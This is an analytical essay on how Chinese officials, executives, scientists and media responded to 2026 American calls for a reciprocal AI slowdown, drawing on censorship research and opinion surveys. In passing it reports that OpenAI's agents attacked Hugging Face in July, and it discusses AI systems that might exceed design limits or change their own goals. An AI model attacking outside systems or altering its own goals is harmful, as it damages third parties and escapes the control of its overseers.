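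Relations were already bad before the essay appeared. On 9 September Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, listed what Americans had said and done in a single week. Three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of distilling American models. The deputy director of the CIA had called private Chinese technology companies legitimate targets for espionage. A report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had discussed military strikes on Chinese data centres if China seemed likely to reach human-level AI first. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* quoted the report's lead author as conceding that such strikes risked military escalation.

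Hu admitted that a think-tank report is not American policy, but concluded that Chinese people should not expect the United States to keep to rules. This distrust is a bigger obstacle to a reciprocal pause than the maxim, because someone who expects the other side to cheat will refuse even a pause that would make both countries safer.

Chinese commentators had also been suspicious of American talk about AI safety for some time. In July, 科技日报 accused the United States of restricting the release of its best models in the name of safety to keep its technological lead. It cited Washington's June export controls on two Anthropic models and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. So when Amodei asked for a slowdown and chip controls together, readers of the Chinese press could already explain the request as an attempt to keep that lead.

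### Global Times and the foreign ministry

Global Times replied the day after the essay appeared. Its commentary, which Beijing Daily also posted online, called the essay a "Cold War script" for AI. According to the commentator, Amodei wanted to hold China back first and only then seek a conditional agreement to slow down together. The commentator named three containment measures: the ban on chips and equipment, the campaign against distillation, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

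The first two would make it harder for Chinese companies to develop AI. The third would hurt only someone who meant to steal the weights or use stolen ones. A reciprocal pause would also need the third, because a country with stolen weights could exceed the agreed limit without training anything.

The commentator accepted that rapid AI progress had brought a danger of losing control, and called this a problem for all humanity. The commentator also argued that cutting China out of the global AI industry would increase that danger and would be a pointless way to control the pace. A supporter of a reciprocal slowdown could use the same argument, because it implies that any effective limit must include China. But the commentary contains no offer to slow down if Washington lifts its restrictions.

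The foreign ministry answered at its press conference on 14 September, according to the ministry transcript reproduced in NetEase's *2026年9月14日外交部发言人郭嘉昆主持例行记者会* (2026). A Reuters reporter asked about the call for companies to slow down and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that AI affects the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should help make it open, inclusive and beneficial. He said that spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI.

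Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) translated "threat narratives" as "fear-mongering", which sounds in English as though Guo was dismissing the dangers of AI. The Chinese phrase could mean that, or it could mean stories about a threat from China, which the reporter had just brought up. The second reading is more likely, because Framework 3.0, which warns about AI outrunning human control, came out the same day.

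Guo didn't mention slowing down, and news outlets differed on what he was answering. Vedomosti, relaying Bloomberg, reported that China had rejected the call to slow AI. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented his words as a reply to the proposed restrictions on China. The ABC headline fits the transcript better.

Bloomberg also reported, according to Vedomosti's summary, that Beijing feared Washington would use AI safety to justify new restrictions, and that the Chinese authorities showed no willingness to slow down voluntarily. Guo's other answers that day support this. He described Xi Jinping's new proposals to the BRICS group of emerging economies, including an open-source AI zone that China would build. A government that had decided to slow down would be unlikely to promote such a project. On 15 September Guo added that AI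 development and governance require "true multilateralism", according to Xinhua. This suggests that China would not accept terms set by a few American companies.

Other governments were reluctant too. According to Amar Ujala, Germany's digital ministry said that stopping AI development was not the right step for Europe, which needed AI to strengthen its digital sovereignty. A spokesman for the British prime minister welcomed the discussion but wanted policy to rest on solid evidence. The German reasoning is close to the maxim because it treats a lack of development as a source of dependence. Officials can evidently reach that view without being influenced by a Chinese slogan or fearing Chinese censorship.

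### Huawei's case for accelerating

Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, responded to the calls by saying that Chinese developers could not yet perceive the risks of frontier AI and should accelerate until they could. He told the company's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September that American developers, who had far more computing power, recognized those risks because only they knew how advanced their own systems were, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews.

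Xu didn't accuse the Americans of lying or exaggerating. If anything, he assumed that they had seen something real. That makes his conclusion strange, because Chinese developers don't need to speed up to check a danger that those ahead of them have already reported. His argument works only if Chinese systems are so weak that the danger is still far off, and if their developers will notice it in time to slow down.

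Chinese executives disagreed, sometimes within one company, about how far China trailed the United States in AI. In January, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). In June, a general manager at Alibaba's cloud business said that China still lagged in computing power but was only "100 days behind" in the abilities of its best models, as Xinmei Shen reported for the South China Morning Post in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (2026).

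If the June figure was right and the gap stayed the same, Chinese models would have matched July's American agents by October or early November, less than two months after Xu spoke. The figure is one executive's estimate at an investors' conference, and a swarm of agents needs a lot of computing power as well as a capable model. But unless the true gap is much larger, the advice to "accelerate until you feel the risk" would have applied only for a short time.

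Xu may want safer AI agents, but he also has a commercial interest in building many more of them, because Huawei makes AI chips. He admitted that the company could not yet make enough equipment to meet demand within China. At the same conference, Huawei launched a computing architecture meant to join up to a million processors into one machine. Xu forecast that agents would handle more than 90 percent of the world's AI traffic by 2035, and he named agent security and privacy as one of Huawei's priorities.

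The chip shortage still gives Xu's argument some force. Chinese developers were already moving more slowly than they wanted because they lacked chips. Asking them to slow down voluntarily as well would look quite different from asking an American laboratory with plenty of computing power to hold back. Xu wanted China to make its own chips so that others could not control it in the AI race. Xi Jinping made the same complaint about dependence on foreign technology in 2016, and Xu could make it without the maxim.

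### The talks that followed the September summit

After Xi and Donald Trump met in Washington in late September, their governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Concordia AI's newsletter had already reported the launch of a China–US dialogue in May, so the summit probably formalized existing contacts.

The September arrangements are narrow. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao noted that Reuters and The New York Times both described the cooperation as starting with warnings about safety incidents and crisis communication. This was closer to the American preference for practical bilateral steps than to the broad multilateral system China had been promoting.

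A foreign reporter put this to Guo on 28 September and asked whether China was changing its position. According to China Review News, he answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue. He neither denied that the arrangement followed American thinking nor explained what the two sides would discuss.

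None of the public accounts of the dialogue mentions the pace of development, and neither government is known to have put it on the agenda. Before the summit, Trump had refused to slow down. The American government therefore never asked China to accept a reciprocal slowdown, and China's reaction to Amodei doesn't show how it would respond to such a request. China didn't propose a reciprocal slowdown either, though Xi could have tested the American position by doing so.

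An incident mechanism would do little to verify a slowdown, because a report of an accident after it has happened does not show how many chips a laboratory is using or what it is training. The mechanism could still be useful later if both governments agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident, because they could then agree to suspend a particular kind of work if one occurred.

By December the mechanism's status was unclear. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it at the November summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen.

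### The Hong Kong forum

Amodei and Altman each published another essay on 30 November, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. The Free Press Journal reported that both were uneasy about the speed of AI and wrote that they had already been holding back work at their own companies. Altman added that holding back had hurt OpenAI against its competitors. Amodei set out five principles for AI legislation, including the speed limit on recursive self-improvement described earlier.

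Several senior Chinese experts responded within days at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organized with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. The English and Russian accounts of their remarks both rely on one South China Morning Post report, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that development is paramount. He added that regulators should not restrict AI merely because of one concern or another, according to the version from the Russian news agency TASS carried by the site sia.ru. He said they should concentrate on making systems reliable and trustworthy, and restrict only those that might go beyond their design limits or change their own goals.

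Gao's exception is closer to Amodei's second essay than the headlines about rejection suggest. A system that builds a more capable successor without much supervision could easily exceed the limits its designers set, so the exception might cover some of what Amodei wanted to slow down. The two proposals still differ, since Gao might allow a laboratory to let AI systems design better models at full speed while people kept the goals fixed.

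Gong Ke objected to the people making the calls, saying that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. His point about interests is fair, because Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese companies whose models are often cheaper. But it applies to Xu Zhijun as well. Market forces are also part of the problem that Amodei and Altman described. If slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, its rivals will benefit from not slowing down, regardless of the evidence about danger.

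Gong compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation. He called AI an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and he wanted the law to require developers to report incidents. The comparison supports more restraint than he seems to have intended. Aviation regulators certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers, and they can ground the whole fleet after a crash. An AI regulator with the same powers could hold back a model until its developer showed that it was safe. If nobody knew how to show that, frontier AI development would slow considerably.

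Gong was more specific about the incident mechanism than either government had been. He asked China and the United States to put it into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report. Mandatory reporting would also produce the evidence that he thought should determine the pace of AI development, so his objection to a slowdown could weaken if the reported incidents were serious enough.

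Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, cautioned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, Gao's regulators could not be sure which systems to restrict until a model had already crossed its limits, and Xu's developers could not count on recognizing the risk in time to slow down.

The panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, the most alarming part of the American case for slowing down. But DonanımHaber's account suggests that Xue preferred better mechanisms for monitoring models to a slowdown. Gao thought cooperation between the two countries would speed up AI progress, which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei wanted from it.

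### Which objections used the maxim?

The Chinese replies contain four objections to slowing down. An American negotiator would need to know which one a speaker holds, because each requires a different answer.

| Objection | Who raised it | What might answer it | Maxim used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal is hostile | Global Times, and Guo Jiakun less directly | Separating a slowdown from chip controls | No |
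| The evidence is insufficient | Gong Ke | Shared reports of serious incidents | Not in his reported Hong Kong remarks |
| China is behind | Xu Zhijun | Chinese models that show the same dangers | No |
| Development comes first | Gao Wen | Proof that the danger outweighs the benefits | No, but a paraphrase |

The maxim did appear elsewhere in the debate that autumn, in the headline of Caixin's interview with Gong Ke. This makes Gong the only person in the table with a clear link to it, but his objection in Hong Kong was about evidence and vested interests.

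Three of the objections could stop applying, since the Americans could drop the chip controls, more incidents could occur, and Chinese models could catch up. Only Gao's looks permanent, and even he would restrict some systems. Someone who believed the maxim without qualification would have no reason to make these exceptions or to raise the other objections.

The objections are also in some tension. Global Times described China as one of the world's largest and most open suppliers of AI, too important for anyone to exclude. Four days later, Xu described Chinese developers as too far behind to perceive the risks. Both can be true, since a country can supply many cheap models without having the most powerful ones, but they lead to different demands. If China is too important to exclude, it should be part of any agreement on pace from the start, whereas on Xu's view it should join only after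 it has caught up.

### Did anyone in China agree?

No named official, executive or scientist in mainland China is known to have endorsed Amodei's call between September and December. The closest precedent is Zeng Yi's advice in January to slow down slightly on the way to superintelligence. Chinese newspapers did discuss the question, for example in the People's Daily Online article of 1 October.

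Some Chinese companies became more careful without calling it a slowdown. Concordia AI's newsletter reported a staged release of Zhipu's model GLM-5.3 in September. In October it covered a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi models for cyberattacks. A staged release delays public access to a model, but the company can train the next one in the meantime. Gao and Gong recommend precautions like these, and American laboratories take them too.

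There is also no documented case of a Chinese platform removing a post because its author agreed with Amodei. This is only weak evidence that censors left such posts alone, because quick deletions and self-censorship are hard to see from abroad.

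## Is it the maxim, censorship or conviction that keeps calls for a pause rare?

Few people in China have publicly asked for a pause, and there are three plausible explanations. Scholars and editors may take the maxim as a hint about what is safe to say. Censors may delete calls for a pause, while the state makes it hard to organize a campaign for one. Or most Chinese experts may think a pause is a bad idea, or expect to lose from one.

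These explanations predict different things. If people are holding back because of the maxim, they should soften what they publish with reassurances about development and say more in private. If censors are responsible, calls for a pause should appear online and then vanish, and people who organize around them should get into trouble. If conviction is the reason, few people should support a pause even in anonymous surveys, and support should grow as evidence of danger mounts or China catches up with the United States.

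More than one explanation can apply to the same person. A professor may doubt that a pause would work, expect an editor to cut any paragraph in favour of one, and know of no group to join. The maxim also overlaps with conviction, because someone who thinks that falling behind is the worst danger already believes the maxim. It is a separate explanation only if it changes what people say when they don't believe it or haven't made up their minds.

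### How a hint could work without an order

Nobody has to forbid calls for a pause for the maxim to discourage them. It could happen in five steps:

1. The leadership signals that development matters most. The maxim in the 2025 white paper is one such signal. Another is the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which aims for AI to reach more than 70 percent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times.
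2. No known rule explains what the signal means for an article about pausing AI, so editors, funders and scholars have to guess.
3. The possible mistakes are not equally costly. An editor who cuts a harmless paragraph loses nothing, but one who prints a forbidden paragraph may lose a job.
4. The editor therefore cuts the paragraph, the funder chooses another project, and the scholar adds that safety is not meant to hinder development.
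5. Other people read only the cautious versions, assume that everyone agrees, and write more cautiously themselves.

The guessing and the unequal consequences are the best documented parts of this. In *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) interviewed people involved in censoring social media and found them very unsure what the government required, especially at small sites with few official connections. They suggest the vagueness may sometimes be deliberate, because it is easier to keep people away from "a fuzzy line than a clearly drawn one".

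The three political scientists also found that government-run sites held back more posts for review than private sites did. A government employee who lets a dangerous post through could immediately lose their job, whereas a private site attracts users by publishing as much as it can. They studied social media, but editors at state newspapers are also government employees and probably make similar calculations.

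There is less evidence about funders. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, noted that funding for AI safety research in China was still weak and that the state had not invested much in it, for example through grants from the national science foundation. That leaves fewer scholars whose job is to think about the dangers. Weak funding doesn't show that any funder turned down an applicant for favouring a pause.

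Reassurances are easy to find, such as Zeng Yi's 2023 English essay, which turned a letter demanding a pause into one in favour of healthy development. A subtler case is the "AI-45° Law" of Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Zhou thinks that safety and capability should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He also often points out that safety work is behind. A laboratory that took both statements literally would have to hold back its models until safety caught up. Zhou instead talks about balance and better safety research, either because that is what he believes or because it is safer to say.

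According to Logogram, a newsletter about Chinese AI, savvy people in China generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, but experts have considerable freedom within their own field when the leadership has not settled on a view. The newsletter treats what they choose to talk about in those cases as some indication of what they think.

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is harder to fit into this explanation. He signed the 2023 pause letter, but in a mid-2025 interview he argued that one shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp and should build stronger shields. He may have changed his position because he sensed that calls for a pause were unwelcome. But he also claimed in the interview that the letter was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram points out that this is implausible, but Huang would be unlikely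 to boast of the letter's success if he thought it unsafe to have supported a pause.

Some Chinese outlets also published pieces that the hint should have stopped. In April 2023 a comment in China Daily called for a "suspension button" for giant AI systems and described it as the only way to keep them from becoming uncontrollable. That month the Politburo called for attention to general-purpose AI, which gave editors a very clear signal in favour of development. Wen Hui Bao and People's Daily both still published Zeng's requests for restraint afterwards.

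Official texts can also ask for slower AI adoption. On 23 October 2026 the State Council told local governments to be prudent about the "scope, intensity and pace" of AI deployment in labour-intensive industries. Sinification's *China's AI Jobs Problem* describes such a clear official request to slow adoption as new. In June an editorial in Workers' Daily, the newspaper of the official trade unions, had already urged caution about AI whose only purpose is to replace workers. The editorial called for government to have a say in such decisions instead of leaving them to the market, according to The Straits Times' *AI wave sparks alarm in China with call to protect worker rights*.

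Both texts are about jobs, and neither would slow model training. In its guidelines, the State Council even tells universities to expand AI programmes "at an exceptional pace". But a scholar who wants to recommend a slower pace can now cite the State Council, at least on deployment. Hints can therefore widen a debate as well as narrow it. Xi Jinping gave another such hint in a July speech when he referred explicitly to "loss of control", which DigiChina's *Forum* singles out as the speech's new element.

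I think people in Chinese institutions probably take hints about AI, but it is much less clear that the maxim is the hint they take. The AI+ plan, the leadership's formula and ordinary careerism would all lead them to write the same reassuring sentences. An editor's account of why they cut a paragraph, or an author's draft to compare with the printed version, would be better evidence, but nobody has published either.

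### What censors deleted in 2011 and 2013

The best-known research on Chinese censorship suggests that censors care less about opinions than about crowds. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded each post before the censors could read it, then checked repeatedly whether it was still online. They covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts.

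Censors removed about 13 percent of posts overall. A topic's sensitivity made less difference than one might expect. Censors removed 24 percent of posts on topics the researchers had classed as highly sensitive, and 16 or 17 percent of posts on the others.

Censorship depended far more on whether a topic was connected to people acting together. The researchers identified 87 surges of discussion, traced each one to an event, and compared the percentage of posts censored during the surge with the percentage censored outside it. For events with "collective action potential", censorship was on average 27 percentage points higher during the surge. For government policies it was 1 point lower, and for other news 4 points lower.

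They counted three kinds of event as having collective action potential: offline protests or organized crowds, news about people who had organized such things before, and nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests in the past. Censors deleted posts about these events whether they praised or criticized the government. Censors even deleted a false rumour that iodized salt protects against radiation, apparently because it had led crowds to buy salt after the Fukushima disaster.

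Counting deleted posts can't prove what caused the deletions, so in 2013 King and colleagues ran an experiment. They opened accounts on 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts written by their assistants. They varied at random whether a post supported or criticized the government and whether it was about a collective action event. Writing about such an event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, while criticizing the government made almost no difference.

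These findings suggest that a 2013 Weibo post calling for China to stop training large models would probably have stayed up, because it only criticized a policy. Censors would probably have deleted, within a day, an invitation to demonstrate outside a data centre. A petition falls between the two. King and colleagues found that censors left alone posts about collective action that took place only online, so an online open letter might also have survived.

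Other researchers disagree about what censors look for. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship in China, cites Tai's 2014 argument that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens the regime's legitimacy. A call for a worldwide pause doesn't do that, but a post blaming the Party for racing towards a catastrophe might. The two theories therefore predict the same treatment for a mild call but different treatment for an angry one.

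The research is also old. King and colleagues found that censors in 2013 made the decisive judgments by hand because automatic keyword filters worked so poorly that they held back slightly more posts praising the government than posts criticizing it. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that powerful AI systems now help with censorship in both the public and private sectors. A language model can recognize a call for a pause even without obvious keywords, so censors could now suppress a single opinion that would have been hard to find in 2013.

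There are signs that the Chinese authorities have become less tolerant of pessimism. The New York Times' *China Punishes 'Excessively Pessimistic' Social Media Users* (2025) reported on the punishment of people for bleak posts. The Star mentions that censors removed posts about self-driving vehicle crashes after the crashes attracted wide attention online, and that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. A post about a crash doesn't call for protest, but it embarrasses an industry that the government is promoting. A post about a Chinese model that escaped its developers' control would do the same.

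### What the missing deletions and leaks can tell us

The lack of documented deletions proves little, because posts can be blocked before outsiders see them. In the 2013 experiment, automatic filters held back 40 percent of the researchers' posts for checking, and 63 percent of those never appeared. That amounts to about a quarter of everything they submitted. Many of the submitted posts were about protests and other tense events, so the share for ordinary posts would presumably be lower.

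King and colleagues said in 2013 that their method could not detect self-censorship, and that arrests, threats and the silence they cause were probably the most important things it left out.

Leaked orders would be more direct evidence of censorship, and large collections of them exist. The advocacy group Human Rights in China describes 718 censorship directives to the video platform LeTV, which the website China Digital Times published (HRIC, 2026). No leaked directive about AI risk or a pause has come to light, but this doesn't settle whether the subject is censored. The LeTV directives went to only one company and run from 2017 to 2020, ending more than two years before the pause letter. A platform may also delete posts without any directive because it guesses that censors would object.

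Even a confirmed deletion would be hard to interpret. HRIC also reports that a Tencent platform apparently blocked a clip from the Party's own 105th anniversary ceremony for suspected violations of national policy. A system that makes such mistakes will occasionally delete a post about pausing AI by accident. To show a policy of deleting calls for a pause, one would need to find many deleted posts, and similar posts opposing a pause that stayed up.

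### The obstacles to a campaign

The prediction from censorship research is much clearer for organizers. One of the most heavily censored cases in the 2011 data was Chen Fei, an environmentalist in Wenzhou. He had founded a group with more than 400 registered members that created China's first village without plastic bags, which eventually led to legislation. Although the central government supported him, censors removed every post supporting him on a local website, probably because he had a record of getting people to act together.

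Someone who started a Chinese movement for an AI pause would resemble Chen more than Zeng. Even if the demand were entirely loyal and backed by quotations from Xi about loss of control, it could alarm the censors once several hundred people had joined.

The registration rules also make it harder to organize a campaign for a pause. China's regulations on social organizations generally require a group to find an official sponsor in its field before the civil affairs authorities will register it. A group campaigning for a pause would probably have to seek sponsorship from a department or state institution responsible for promoting AI. Since 2017, foreign non-profit organizations have also had to find an official sponsor and register with the police before opening an office, so an American group that campaigns for a halt could not simply set up a branch in Beijing.

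China doesn't permit independent trade unions either, and The Star notes that unions have been among the most vocal critics of AI in the West. The Workers' Daily editorial shows that China's official unions can complain strongly about AI, but they belong to the Party's system and can't mobilize their members against AI.

China instead has Zeng and Yao's China AI Safety and Development Association. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it has no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, though an official of the state planning commission has confirmed that the government backs it. Ordinary engineers can't join it because it is a coalition of existing institutions.

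These limits explain the lack of a movement much better than they explain the lack of individual voices. A professor doesn't need to register to write an article. Zhou Hui, Zeng and Gong Ke have all published their views on how to control AI, and the rules on organizations did not prevent a colleague of theirs from recommending a pause.

### Surveys of students and researchers

Anonymous surveys are the best available test of conviction, and two have asked people in China about a pause. Zeng's research centres, CLAI and CAIEG, ran the first, *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). By 4 April, within days of the letter's publication, 566 people had answered its online questionnaire. Corvino and Li conducted the second in April 2024 among 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two leading universities. For comparison, they cite 2023 American polls by the polling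 company YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities.

| Survey | Who answered | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAI and CAIEG, 2023 | 566 people in China, many in AI-related fields | Pause for at least six months above the level of GPT-4 | 27.4% | 30.6% |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | Worldwide pause on large-scale AI for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% |
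| YouGov, 2023 | US respondents | Pause on certain kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | Pause like the one in the 2023 letter | 51% | 25% |

In the first survey, another 5.7 percent wanted to pause all research on large models, which brings total support to 33 percent, slightly more than the opposition. A further 29.5 percent thought a pause would have no effect.

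People who worked on large models were slightly less enthusiastic about the pause. More than 24 percent of both these specialists and other AI researchers supported it, while 45.7 percent of the specialists opposed it. The published percentages suggest there were only about 70 specialists, so a few different answers would have changed the result noticeably. Among the specialists, 81.4 percent wanted ethics, safety and governance rules to be mandatory for every large model used in public services.

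Some respondents who opposed a pause thought that large models do more good than harm, or that China could develop and govern them at the same time. Others thought that nobody would really stop, that six months would change nothing, or that people exaggerated what the models could do. Fear of falling behind the United States is not among the reasons that Zeng and his colleagues report. A few supporters of a pause mentioned international rivalry as a reason to stop, because it made large models dangerous. If the maxim had been on many people's minds, it should have appeared among the reasons for opposing a pause. However, the researchers summarized the answers themselves and may have left out politically awkward ones.

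The students were more opposed to a pause than the 2023 respondents, but over a third of them still wanted one. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, so at least 15 percent must have held that view and still supported a pause. Only 17 percent worried that AI could threaten the human race, so at least half of those who supported a pause must have had some other reason, perhaps privacy, which was the students' greatest concern about AI.

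Larger surveys show the same optimism but include no question about a pause. According to The Star, KPMG found in a 47-country survey that 69 percent of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, where the figures were over 85 percent for China and under 45 percent for the United States. The student survey shows why one can't infer opposition to a pause from these numbers.

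Corvino and Li warn that people in an authoritarian state may give the expected answer out of fear. Their survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat accounts to receive a few yuan for taking part. Fear would most likely have reduced the number who admitted to wanting a pause. The first survey may overstate support for a pause, because Zeng had signed the letter and people who shared his worries had more reason to fill in his questionnaire. Neither sample represents China, and comparing Beijing's best students with ordinary American adults exaggerates or hides a national difference by an unknown amount.

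Still, two different surveys a year apart both found that about a third of respondents supported a pause. If support among senior scientists is similar, conviction explains why only a minority in China favors a pause, but not why that minority is so quiet. Some of the silence may be ordinary, since most Americans who support a pause never campaign for it. Both surveys are also old. No comparable survey of Chinese AI experts has appeared since DeepSeek's success, which might have lowered support, or since the incidents of 2026, which might have raised it.

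### Why someone might sincerely oppose a pause

Many people in China have seen technology improve their lives within a generation. The Star quotes the technology writer Afra Wang on her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock and is now addicted to shopping on her phone. Delivery drones fly above her apartment. Most leading Chinese chatbots are free, and people use AI to choose a restaurant or avoid a hospital queue. Bai Guo, a business professor in Shanghai, told the newspaper that people find these services useful, while dangers such as unemployment still feel remote.

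openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* traces the same attitude to memories of poverty and national humiliation, and to a belief that nobody can resist technological progress. Someone with those memories doesn't need the maxim to conclude that a country must not fall behind. The phrase may be popular because it expresses what they already think.

But apparent enthusiasm for AI may be fear. Asterisk points out that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and that their optimism and fear can look identical from outside. A worker who is learning to use AI as fast as possible may love it or be terrified of being left behind, and in either case wouldn't tell a pollster that AI should stop.

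Officials, too, can voice fear of AI and still want to develop it faster. At a security industry fair in Beijing in June 2023, Liu Caixia, a director at a police research institute, said that academics were "feeling fear" and recalled films in which machines keep humans as pets. She still wanted to push forward and use AI in new fields, according to an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek's *Cooperation or Competition?*. At the same fair, an executive of a company under the police ministry said it was imperative to replace American technology with Chinese chips.

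Other experts see little to pause because they doubt that large models are so powerful. Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of the internet regulator, called them overhyped and still far from being real tools of production, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*. In November 2023 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said that companies continuing to develop their own basic models was a tremendous waste of social resources. If they had followed his advice, fewer laboratories would have been training large models, which a supporter of a pause might welcome. He could say this publicly because he was complaining about waste and Baidu already had a model.

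Expectations about timing also matter. Huang predicted in 2024 that in about 20 years AI would be able to do everything humans can. Someone who expects that will see little point in a six-month pause now, even if he takes the danger as seriously as any American.

### What Chinese companies would lose

Chinese laboratories have commercial reasons to oppose a pause, and lagging behind American models strengthens those reasons. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the year's main Chinese AI conference, finds that American chip controls are hurting Chinese companies, which are not fully getting around them at the frontier. Xu Zhijun's company was in this position when he advised accelerating.

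Chinese laboratories also make little money at home from text chatbots and general assistants, so they increasingly depend on customers abroad, who can easily switch to a better American model. A Chinese laboratory that paused alone would lose the growing part of its business. A reciprocal pause would remove much of this objection, since the American models would stop improving too.

If lag and economic weakness make China reluctant to restrain AI, its policy should change as its technological position and economy change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Chinese AI policy has shifted between control and growth in cycles since 2017, depending on how advanced the leaders thought China was and how the economy was doing. The lenient rules of July 2023 fit this pattern, since they followed the shock of ChatGPT. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the leaders were confident about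 technology again but still worried about the economy. According to Carnegie, this was the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and the economy had moved in opposite directions, which made the next step hard to predict.

The maxim gives no reason to expect such a cycle, because it is just as true, or false, when China is ahead as when it is behind. Policy nevertheless shifts with China's position, which suggests that leaders are weighing benefits and drawbacks, and that they find the maxim useful when they want to emphasize growth.

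### Dong Ting on risk talk as a contest

Chinese experts may also distrust the warnings themselves. In September 2025, Dong asked in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* why countries that agree AI might threaten human survival go straight back to competing. Dong's answer, published in China Daily and on the website of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, is that defining AI risk has become part of the competition.

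The argument goes that people could measure the blast and radiation of nuclear weapons before designing rules for them, but nobody can show in the same way whether the greatest danger from AI is mass unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence. Each side therefore promotes the definition of the danger that suits it. Americans emphasize existential risk from frontier models, which makes their own companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans emphasize ethics and trust, where they have experience as regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise each stress the kind of safety research they are good at.

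Dong also applies this to China, whose description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. But Dong doesn't conclude that the dangers are imaginary. Solid research, emergency plans and practical safeguards are necessary however people define the risk.

Readers who accept this argument will respond to a call for a pause by asking who benefits. That was a reasonable question about Dario Amodei's September essay, which demanded chip controls, but knowing who benefits from a warning doesn't show whether it is true. For example, OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face in July, even though OpenAI had an interest in how people understood the attack.

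Dong's recommendations would also make a pause difficult. Dong thinks a single framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary, and prefers "competitive governance laboratories" in which countries try different rules and learn from one another. This might work for medical chatbots, but not for a reciprocal pause, because China and the United States would need to agree on what both must stop. So Dong gives a reason, unrelated to falling behind, to reject a pause.

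The same Tsinghua centre has published a more hopeful view. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a participant in talks between the two countries writes that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is going, and that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. This passage appeared in print, so it doesn't show Chinese experts being more reserved in print than in closed meetings, which would support the idea that they take hints.

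### What the United States can and can't show

Official opposition to a slowdown and the argument that the other side would win are not enough to stop people from calling for one. Donald Trump also refuses to slow AI down, because he fears the United States would lose to its rival. Yet more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and the heads of several of those companies called for a slowdown two months later.

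Something else must differ in China, and the freedom to organize is an obvious candidate. American engineers can circulate a letter among rival companies and publish the signatures without government permission. Engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba who did the same would be organizing outside the government's control, about a technology that the government counts as a source of national strength. China Media Project argues that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. It also found that a set of sample questions for testing Chinese chatbots presents the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Engineers who have to train models to be wary of activists therefore know that the authorities distrust activism.

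But the two countries also differ in other ways. The American signatories worked in an industry with the most advanced models and could see dangerous behaviour before anyone else. Their companies were ahead, so a pause would have protected their position. Americans were also much more in favour of a pause in 2023 polls. Any of these differences could produce more signatures, and comparing two countries isn't enough to separate their effects.

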